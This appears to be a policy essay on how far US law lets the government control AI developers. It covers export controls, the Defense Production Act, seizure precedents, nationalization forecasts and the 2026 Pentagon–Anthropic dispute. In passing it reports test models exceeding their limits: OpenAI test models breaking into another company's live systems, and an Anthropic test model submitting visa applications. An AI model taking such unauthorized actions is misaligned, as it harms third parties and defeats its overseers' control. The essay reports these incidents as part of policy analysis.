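Title I of the DPA gives the government some control over use by letting it go ahead of other customers. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's alert, explains that certain agencies can give their orders a priority rating, which requires suppliers to put them ahead of unrated or lower-rated work. An agency could use a rated order to get computing time or chips before commercial customers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the power to speed up production of masks and ventilators.

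It is less clear whether a rated order can require a company to change its product. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government was demanding. If a company already sells a service, an order to serve the military first is close to how Title I has always worked. An order to retrain a model without its restrictions would require something the company does not make, and is much harder to defend as a priority order.

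Title I also requires the president to make two findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and the government must be unable to meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A trained model fits the scarcity condition poorly, because copying it costs almost nothing. The chips that run it are scarce, so the law gives the government a better claim to a developer's computing capacity than to its software.

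A supply-chain-risk designation is a form of pressure. The statute lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases if an adversary might sabotage or subvert its products. The supplier loses business but keeps control of its model and its decisions. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced such a designation against Anthropic in 2026, he also claimed to bar military contractors from any business with the company, which speakers on a Lawfare podcast likened to a secondary boycott. The statute, however, covers the government's own purchases and the subcontracts under them. The threat of a designation can still change a company's behaviour, but only if the company fears losing the business more than it dislikes the government's demand.

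Export-control law comes closest to release authority. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, at least to some countries. "Export" here includes showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States and posting non-public data on the internet. The department can also act quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without the usual public rule-making. LawAI cites a letter to Nvidia on 26 August 2022 that immediately restricted certain chip exports to China and Russia.

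These rules don't give the department general authority over sales to Americans, although Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 cut Americans off too. They also generally exempt software and data that the owner has published without restrictions, so a developer that has already published its weights has largely put them beyond export law.

A rule against publishing weights would raise a constitutional question. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because the rules restrained speech in advance. LawAI thinks the government would have a better case with weights, since weights are instructions for a computer and no human can read them as an argument. No court had settled the question when LawAI wrote.

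Emergency economic powers also depend on a foreign connection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. LawAI counts it as the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the general emergencies statute since 1976. A president could use it to make foreign sales of an AI service conditional on a safety evaluation. But the act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether these include model weights. Ball and Frazier think courts would reject the act as a basis for a general review of American companies' models.

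### American powers to direct and to own

Title III of the DPA lets the government influence research through loans, purchases and subsidies. The government can attach conditions to this funding, but a company that doesn't need the money can refuse it. Title I contains a stronger and much less tested power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". LawAI describes how a president might stretch this power by giving scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions, or by ordering those that don't to prioritize other work. That would amount to directing research. LawAI considers it unlikely because no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and even during the pandemic officials used the DPA to increase the supply of products, never to restrict it.

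The DPA also expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has reauthorized it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and let it lapse in October and November 2025. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It is part of a stopgap funding law that the president signed in early September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the DPA for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Under that bill, a president would have to declare an emergency before using Title I against a developer.

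To take ownership of a company against its will, the government would need to use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means the market value. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* argues that there is a plausible but untested case that frontier AI counts as public use, because the courts read that phrase broadly. The price is a bigger obstacle, since leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and the two sides would argue over how to value models and trade secrets that have no close equivalent on the market. Paying that price also would not give the government the company's researchers.

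Regulation can also become so severe that a court treats it as a taking. Judges weigh the economic damage to the owner, what the owner expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. A testing requirement would almost certainly not count as a taking, but a rule that forced a company to share its only valuable model with competitors might, and the government would then have to compensate the company.

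Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain devices in a war or national emergency. The devices must be able to emit radio waves between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be usable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Computer chips run at a few gigahertz and leak some radiation in that range, so a government lawyer could try to apply the section to a data centre. But Congress was thinking of radio stations that might guide enemy bombers, and a server would be of little use for navigation. When LawAI examined the section, no president had ever used it, and LawAI thought it unlikely to be used for AI.

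None of these laws creates a state monopoly. A president could use several of them to hinder a private developer, but banning private frontier models would require a new act of Congress, as the atomic monopoly did in 1946.

### The Steel Seizure Case

Truman's seizure of the steel mills led to the most important ruling on whether a president can take over an industry without Congress's approval. He issued the order on 8 April 1952, a few hours before a strike was due to begin. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the government.

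Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes. The government argued that the power followed from the president's constitutional roles as chief executive and commander-in-chief. Black replied that a commander-in-chief can't take private property at home to keep production going, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He also found no such power in the president's duty to execute the laws, because that duty implies that someone else makes them.

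The DPA contained a power to requisition property at the time, but the government chose not to use it, calling the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". The DPA no longer contains that power, which lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to Nicastro's (2024) testimony to Congress. A president who wanted to seize an AI developer today would therefore have less help from the DPA than Truman had.

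The ruling leaves more room for seizures than Black's opinion suggests. The encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* says that only Black and Justice William O. Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure, while the other justices in the majority took different views of emergency power. The three dissenters thought the military and economic emergency justified Truman's action. Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, excerpted in Open Casebook, has become the usual guide. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress.

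Much would depend on what Congress had done before a president tried to seize an AI developer. If Congress had considered a seizure power and rejected it, the president would be in about the position Truman was in when the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown*. If Congress had passed a law allowing a takeover under certain conditions, *Youngstown* would be little obstacle, because Justice Black accepted in his opinion that Congress can authorize the taking of private property for public use.

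It may also protect an AI company less well than it protected the steel companies. The government held the mills for 55 days, until the Supreme Court ruled, because an appeals court had suspended a lower court's order to end the seizure. The owners then got their mills back intact. A government that held an AI developer for 55 days could copy its weights, read its code and question its staff. A court could order officials to return or delete everything, but it would struggle to check that they had, and it couldn't make them forget the research methods they had learned.

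### One developer under five arrangements

Suppose an American company called Halden sells access to a closed model and is about to train a successor, which it expects to be very good at finding flaws in software. The table shows who would make the main decisions under five arrangements, if the government used only the powers each one gives it.

| Arrangement | Who decides on training | Who decides on release | Who decides on use |
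|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Mandatory testing | Halden | Halden, once the tests are over; the government, if a model that fails can't go on sale | Halden |
| (b) Priority defence contract | Halden, with whatever chips the order leaves free | Halden | The contract terms for the military; Halden for everyone else |
| (c) 10% state shareholding | Halden's board and managers | Halden's board and managers | Halden's board and managers |
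| (d) Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | The government sets the programme; the contractor chooses methods | The government | The government |
| (e) Outright seizure | The government, through managers who follow its orders | The government | The government |

How much control mandatory testing gives the government depends on whether a model that fails can still be sold. If Halden has to let officials test the new model for 30 days but may then do as it likes, the government gains sight of the model and some time to prepare. If a model that fails can't go on sale, the law is a licensing requirement and the government has release authority. Neither version necessarily stops Halden from training the model or using it internally, and internal use matters a great deal if the model can speed up AI research.

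The priority contract requires Halden to serve the military before other customers. Halden may have to delay its training run because the military's order needs its chips, but the government doesn't choose what Halden trains. Halden can also negotiate limits on military use, unless the law or its need for the contract forces it to accept the military's terms.

In the contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the data centre and the weights and pays Halden to run them. Halden's scientists make hundreds of technical choices that officials may not fully understand, so the government's control over training depends on having a few people who can follow the work. The government has firmer control over release, because Halden has no right to sell what the government owns.

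Seizure gives the government the most formal authority, but it would probably have to keep Halden's managers, as Truman did with the steel companies' managers, because it has few people who could replace them. The government would need an act of Congress to seize Halden, and it would have to pay for the company if the seizure were permanent. Seizing Halden would not give the government a monopoly, because Halden's competitors could carry on as before.

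The 10% shareholding gives the government less control than a licence does, although many people would see it as a step towards nationalization. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few major matters, but they don't normally vote on training runs or releases. Even when they do vote, if each share has one vote and everyone votes, the government needs more than about 44% of the other shareholders' votes to win. A licensing agency that owns no shares can refuse to let Halden release the model.

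The stake may even make the government a weaker regulator. If officials block a release and Halden's share price falls, the Treasury loses money too. A golden share carries a veto however small the holding, so the government could block a decision without a majority of the votes. The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, and can use it to block plant closures and stop jobs being moved abroad. A golden share in Halden with a veto over releases would work much like a licence.

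A government can also gain control of a company by funding it, even if it owns no shares. In March 2009 the US government forced out the chief executive of General Motors while it was still a lender to the company, months before it became the majority owner. General Motors would have gone bankrupt without the loans, so it could hardly refuse. If Halden depended on the government for chips, electricity or most of its revenue, officials might be able to decide far more than the table indicates.

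## The argument that control will tighten as AI grows more capable

American officials have more legal power over AI developers than they use. Many forecasters expect them to use more of it as models improve. The reasoning behind this expectation has four premises:

1. More capable AI matters more to national security.
2. States do not leave capabilities of great importance to national security to private discretion.
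3. Officials will notice what AI can do in time to act.
4. They have the means to act.

If all four premises are true, state control should rise with capability. How it rises depends on what the second premise means. It could mean that states step in only once a technology becomes important enough, so they exert little control below some threshold and a great deal above it. Or it could mean that each increase in importance brings some increase in control. The two best-known forecasts, both from 2024, differ on this point.

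### Aschenbrenner's sudden turn

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers might not become government employees. Aschenbrenner thinks the arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the government could direct the research without owning the companies.

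Aschenbrenner expects state control to tighten suddenly, based on two precedents. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP to deal with Covid. The atomic bomb took longer. After Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee on uranium but gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research, and a full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks a frightening event could have the same effect for AI, such as a model helping a novice make a bioweapon, a model hacking critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies had got into the leading companies. He describes his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, and treats the timing as the open question.

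As of December 2026, no such project exists. The companies are still competitors, and the government has mostly asked them for promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six of them have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

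Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not failed. The technical part has held up fairly well. He expected AI to outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026, and models have since settled several famous problems in mathematics. In July 2026, OpenAI's test models broke into another company's live systems. The break-in did not lead to a government project, which suggests that officials would need a bigger shock to start one.

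The lack of preparation so far is only weak evidence against him, because anyone who predicts a sudden turn expects little preparation until shortly before it. This also makes the forecast hard to test early. If 2028 ends without a merger, a secure site or a vast appropriation, the forecast for that date will have been wrong, although the government could still step in later.

### Cheng and Katzke's gradual escalation

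Cheng and Katzke, writing partly in reply to Aschenbrenner, predict that soft nationalization will happen step by step. They regard full nationalization as a last resort because the companies are enormous, their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business, and American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead.

Three invented scenarios illustrate how state control might grow with the threat. In the mildest, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of leading researchers in 2027 with huge salaries paid upfront. In the second, American intelligence learns in 2029 that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones, and the government draws AI developers into the defence industry. In the most extreme, a biotech start-up discovers in 2035 how to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government then nationalizes the start-up and bans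 private research on the method, but leaves the rest of the industry in private hands.

This forecast fits 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's. The government restricted foreign access to two models, pressed Anthropic over military use and obtained safety pledges from the companies, without taking over a developer. Officials also considered taking public stakes in AI companies, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026). However, Cheng and Katzke gave no dates, and their list of possible measures is so broad that almost any new rule would seem to confirm the forecast. The clearest evidence against it would be a long period of loosening control while AI improved, or a jump straight to a single government project.

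### Whether importance leads to control

The argument's first premise is the least likely to be wrong. In the joint British and American tests of July 2026, the best closed models usually broke through a simulated company network. The White House has also put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of its AI task force, with a defence undersecretary as one of the vice chairs.

In 2024 it was easier to doubt that AI would matter this much. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models could not reason, and pointed out that GPT-4 got no more than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. Models have since improved enough that this objection no longer holds. Still, a defence ministry worries less about a model that proves theorems than about a weaker one that can shut down power stations, so control may follow progress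 in hacking and biology more closely than general capability.

The second premise is more open to dispute. Aschenbrenner argues that a democracy would not let a chief executive command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that a private company probably can't keep out a foreign intelligence service by itself. Grogan (2026) goes further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, claiming that the state is taking charge of AI because of "the structural logic of what it is", whether or not anyone planned this.

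The theory of securitisation gives a reason to doubt that any technology has such a logic. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed the theory to explain why governments treat only some dangers as emergencies. An issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts this, which makes exceptional measures acceptable. This doesn't depend on the number of deaths. Road accidents kill far more Americans than terrorism does, but only terrorism led to mass surveillance and detention without trial.

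On this view, the kind of control officials seek depends partly on how they choose to treat AI. Officials who see it as a threat to the nation are likely to want secrecy and a lead over China, while those who see it as a threat to humanity have more reason to agree with China on limits. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied how great powers had responded to dangers such as nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that they tended to fail to deal with a common danger when they put concern for national security ahead of concern for humanity.

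Critics also say that Aschenbrenner's forecast could be partly self-fulfilling. If officials in Washington come to believe that a government project is inevitable and that China will start one too, they may begin early to avoid falling behind. Chinese officials would see the preparations and respond, which would give each side the evidence of a race that it had lacked. Kannegieter warned that leaders who thought the contest was existential and nearly over could "rationalize almost anything", including nationalizing the companies. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis.

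This is a good objection to the word "inevitable", but a much weaker reason to think tighter control is unlikely. People can forecast political choices, and a forecast is more likely to come true if officials believe it and act on it. The critique is more useful for showing that the outcome depends on who persuades officials, and some people are arguing against tighter control. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control. If his side wins the argument in Washington, the second premise could be false for years, however capable the models become.

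### Whether officials notice in time

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) argues for the third premise. Evidence will build up before AGI arrives, and national security analysts will probably take it seriously before elected politicians do. Monitoring could also start with very few resources. A couple of officials could visit each leading developer, explain that nothing was official yet and ask to follow its progress. The developer would have a reason to agree, since refusing might prompt Congress or the president to intervene.

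Governments can be slow to act even when warned. The physicist Leo Szilard believed that government slowness delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner accepts that the response to AI will also be late and clumsy, but he still expects it to be dramatic. A year's delay is more serious, however, when a technology moves as fast as AI does now.

In October 2026 the White House task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). METR estimates that AI's time horizon now doubles in slightly less time than that. The task force planned a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

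Officials may also notice the danger but hold back because companies persuade them to. A draft executive order from May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump postponed the signing ceremony over concerns of his own, then signed an order less than two weeks later (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The signed version encourages developers to give 30 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

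The final figure is about four-fifths of the way from the draft to what those industry officials wanted. A president who wanted quick releases might have preferred 30 days anyway, so this doesn't prove that the officials captured the government. The companies got a weaker order, but they didn't prevent one. This episode suggests that lobbying can slow the growth of control and make it milder without stopping it.

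Governments would find a fast intelligence explosion harder to deal with. If AI research made several years of progress in a few months, superintelligence could arrive while officials were still consulting on a rule. They might not even know the explosion had begun, because developers test their strongest models internally first. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* concedes that a company could escape control this way, but only if progress was very fast, since its leaders and staff live within the government's reach.

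Some forms of control are also quick, as Anthropic's sudden shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed. An intelligence explosion makes careful control less likely, because a surprised government may have no time to design a licensing system. The government could still intervene suddenly and crudely, by ordering a similar shutdown or sending police to a data centre.

### Whether officials have the means

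The fourth premise is fairly strong inside the United States. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing laws on military technology are broad enough to make resistance foolish, but it took that legal analysis largely from two chatbots, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5. The lawyers at LawAI were more cautious about what existing powers could do. The better argument is that Congress can create new powers within weeks if it is frightened enough, as it did during Covid.

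Those powers would be less effective against models and methods that had already spread. States kept nuclear weapons out of private hands but failed to do the same with strong cryptography, and published model weights are at least as easy to copy as encryption software.

Grogan suggests that a government could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where no company can withdraw it or limit its use. The government would then have the capability it wanted without controlling the developer. At present this is an imperfect substitute, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier and many of them are Chinese. But if open-weight models were good enough for most military and intelligence work, a government could meet many of its needs and leave private developers alone. It would still have to worry about what other people did with the same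 weights.

### When a government wants speed

All four premises could be true and state control could still loosen. Officials who thought AI was vital to national security might decide that the best way to stay ahead of China was to stop supervising American companies, and something like this happened in January 2025.

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. According to the Federal Register (2023), the reports had to cover security, current and planned training runs, and who owned and held the weights. They also had to include the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get a model to do harm. Until the government issued guidance on this testing, developers had to report any results on bioweapons, software flaws, attempts to influence real events and whether a model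 could copy itself.

Until officials set other thresholds, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so the government would learn of most sites where someone could train a frontier model quickly.

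The Commerce Department worked on a more lasting version of the reporting duty. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposed rule on 9 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden's order, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The rule was still a proposal when Donald Trump returned to office.

Biden's order was one of 78 orders and memoranda that Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its opening section, which explains the purpose of the revocations, mentions diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but not AI. Three days later, Trump signed an order on AI, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which attributes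 the country's lead partly to its free markets. According to the immigration lawyers' association AILA, agencies had to identify anything they had done under Biden's order that might hinder American dominance in AI, and suspend, revise or rescind it.

AI models improved throughout this period. At METR's estimated doubling time of seven months, the length of the tasks they could complete grew about fourfold in the roughly fifteen months that Biden's order was in force. State control then fell, and the change of president explains the timing much better than any change in the models. This is strong evidence against the claim that control tightens steadily as AI grows more capable.

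The revocation of Biden's order is weaker evidence against the broader claim that control will eventually be much tighter. The order mainly let officials see what developers were doing. It didn't let them stop a training run or a release, so revoking it gave up little control. Trump's June 2026 order also brought back some of the earlier work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order as a wider form of voluntary oversight, short of licensing, and finds that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

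But the new arrangement depends on cooperation. The White House (2026) promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector". In December 2026, federal officials therefore had a weaker formal right to inspect a training run than they had two years earlier, even though the models were far more capable.

A government that wants faster AI development may drop tests and reports that slow its own companies down, but it has no reason to make theft easier, and it may want more say over where chips and electricity go. Aschenbrenner's project would speed up development under government direction, so a desire for speed could lead to more control of that kind.

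Export controls on chips support this distinction. The Commerce Department has required licences under presidents of both parties since its letter to Nvidia in August 2022, though the details have changed a good deal. In January 2025 the department published a framework that expanded licensing worldwide and added controls on some closed model weights, as BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* recounts. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, and in March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule from review without giving a reason. The withdrawal did not cancel any existing licence.

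The chip controls probably outlasted the reporting duty for two reasons. They are aimed at a foreign rival, even though Nvidia loses sales, whereas the reporting duty fell on American developers. They also rest on a long-established licensing system with its own statute and staff, while the reporting duty depended on one president's order.

### Three shapes the relation could take

Control could follow capability in at least three ways, which would look different over the next few years.

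| Shape | What happens as AI improves | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Control grows a little with each advance, whoever is president | New binding duties in a year without a major incident | Several years of fast progress with no increase in control |
| Ratchet after crises | Control changes little until a crisis, then jumps and mostly stays | A binding measure soon after a serious incident, still in force when the alarm has faded | A serious incident that leads to no lasting measure |
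| Swings with each administration | Control depends mainly on who holds office | A new president reverses earlier measures although the technology has not changed course | A new president from the other party keeps those measures |

Aschenbrenner predicts that state control will tighten in one very large step and not loosen afterward. Cheng and Katzke expect it to tighten more steadily, although they think many of the increases will follow particular scares.

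A change of administration explains the revocation of the reporting duty in January 2025, but not the tightening that followed, because the same president later signed the June 2026 order and set up the task force. Better models, alarming incidents or both must have had some influence. Incidents clearly got the task force's attention, since its first case, according to Stan, was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But control could still loosen again, because a voluntary pledge does very little to prevent it.

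The next serious incident and the change of president due in January 2029 would do most to distinguish these shapes. If Congress responds to the incident with a binding law that is still in place a year or two after the public has lost interest, the ratchet becomes much more plausible. If a successor from the other party keeps Trump's measures, that would be evidence against swings, while revoking them on the first day would be strong evidence for swings.

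Smaller tests will also come before then. The companies' first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, and the task force's 120 days end in mid-February. If a company misses a deadline without consequence, the pledges will have added little control, but if officials respond with a binding rule, control will have increased without a change of president.

Whether control tightens could depend on the kind of control. So far, restrictions on chip exports seem mostly to tighten without loosening again, while the government's right to information from developers seems to expand and shrink. A single measure of "state control" would average the two and hide both patterns.

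Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether state control is tightening. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that members of Congress could use it while drafting legislation. Officials who can privately persuade a company to delay a model have real control over it, but there may be no public record of this. The government's influence could therefore rise steadily while its published orders alternated between strict and loose, or companies could release whatever they liked despite a strict framework on paper.

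## Who decides how the military may use a model

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide how the military may use Claude, Anthropic's model. The dispute left an unusually full public record because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its emails and memos.

### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, allowing the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human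 intervention.

At first the Pentagon accepted these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

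Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were somewhat contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

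At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. CTV News reported that no American company had publicly received the designation before. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, finished a four-page risk memo afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

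### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. A federal court in California reviewed the designation under a 2010 procurement law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

The California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. It held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model running on military systems, although Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

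The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

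On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that quotes the opinion, reports that the majority read the 2018 law as covering any person who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, even with good motives. The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch Claude off remotely, but noted that Anthropic also trains each new version, and that the Pentagon needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage", she concluded that it covers only deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use.

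The majority's definition is very broad, because every developer shapes every new model. In its petition for a rehearing, filed on 13 October, Anthropic argues that the definition gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority did set some limit by writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" what Anthropic might do, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But if refusing a contract term is enough to make the fear reasonable, the limit protects only suppliers that accept the Pentagon's terms.

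In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still expected on 20 November that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law was therefore still in force at the start of December, and the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The California court had rejected Hegseth's much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

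### The case for the Pentagon

An elected president commands the armed forces, Congress writes the laws that bind them, and voters can remove both, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If every supplier could attach its own moral limits to lawful operations, a commander might have to remember a different set of rules for each piece of software. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

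Michael told the court, for example, that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but if Michael's account is right, it is the weakest part of the company's position. An officer facing a missile attack may not have time to call, and a company executive would be deciding whether a military operation could go ahead.

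The Pentagon also worried about whether it could rely on Claude. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it. But military planners also have to consider the next model, which a developer could train to refuse certain tasks, and testers might not discover this before a crisis. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that the California court gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

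### The case for Anthropic

Declining in advance to sell something differs from vetoing an operation, because the customer knows the terms, can plan around them and can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The two limits were also only contractual promises. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude, so its main remedies for a breach would have been to complain, sue or stop supplying new models.

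Anthropic had a practical reason for each exclusion. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting.

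Seventeen former national security officials, including people from Republican and Democratic administrations, later made a related argument in support of Anthropic. They told the court that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have a capability for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could use one lawfully (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Accepting the exclusion would have made little practical difference to the Pentagon if, as it could reply, it was defending a principle and had no plan for such surveillance.

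A company's right to decline is easier to defend when the customer has alternatives. If only one company had a model that could stop a major cyberattack, that company could decide what the country was able to do by refusing to supply it. In 2026 the Pentagon had alternatives, and Hegseth told Anthropic that there were "many other vendors to choose from".

### Lawful, reliable and final

The dispute mixed together three questions: whether a use is lawful, whether the model is good enough for it, and who makes the final decision.

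An "all lawful uses" clause leaves open what is lawful. For a secret programme, the government's own lawyers usually decide that first, and a court may not consider it for years, if ever. An agency might, for example, lawfully hold location data, phone records and social media posts for millions of Americans. Until recently it had too few analysts to study more than a small number of them, but a model could compile a file on everyone in the data. Each step might be legal under rules whose authors assumed analysts would be scarce. A company can accept that the government should act within the law and still doubt that the law protects people well enough. Congress is the natural body to fix this, but it may take years, and the company and the government need contract terms in the meantime.

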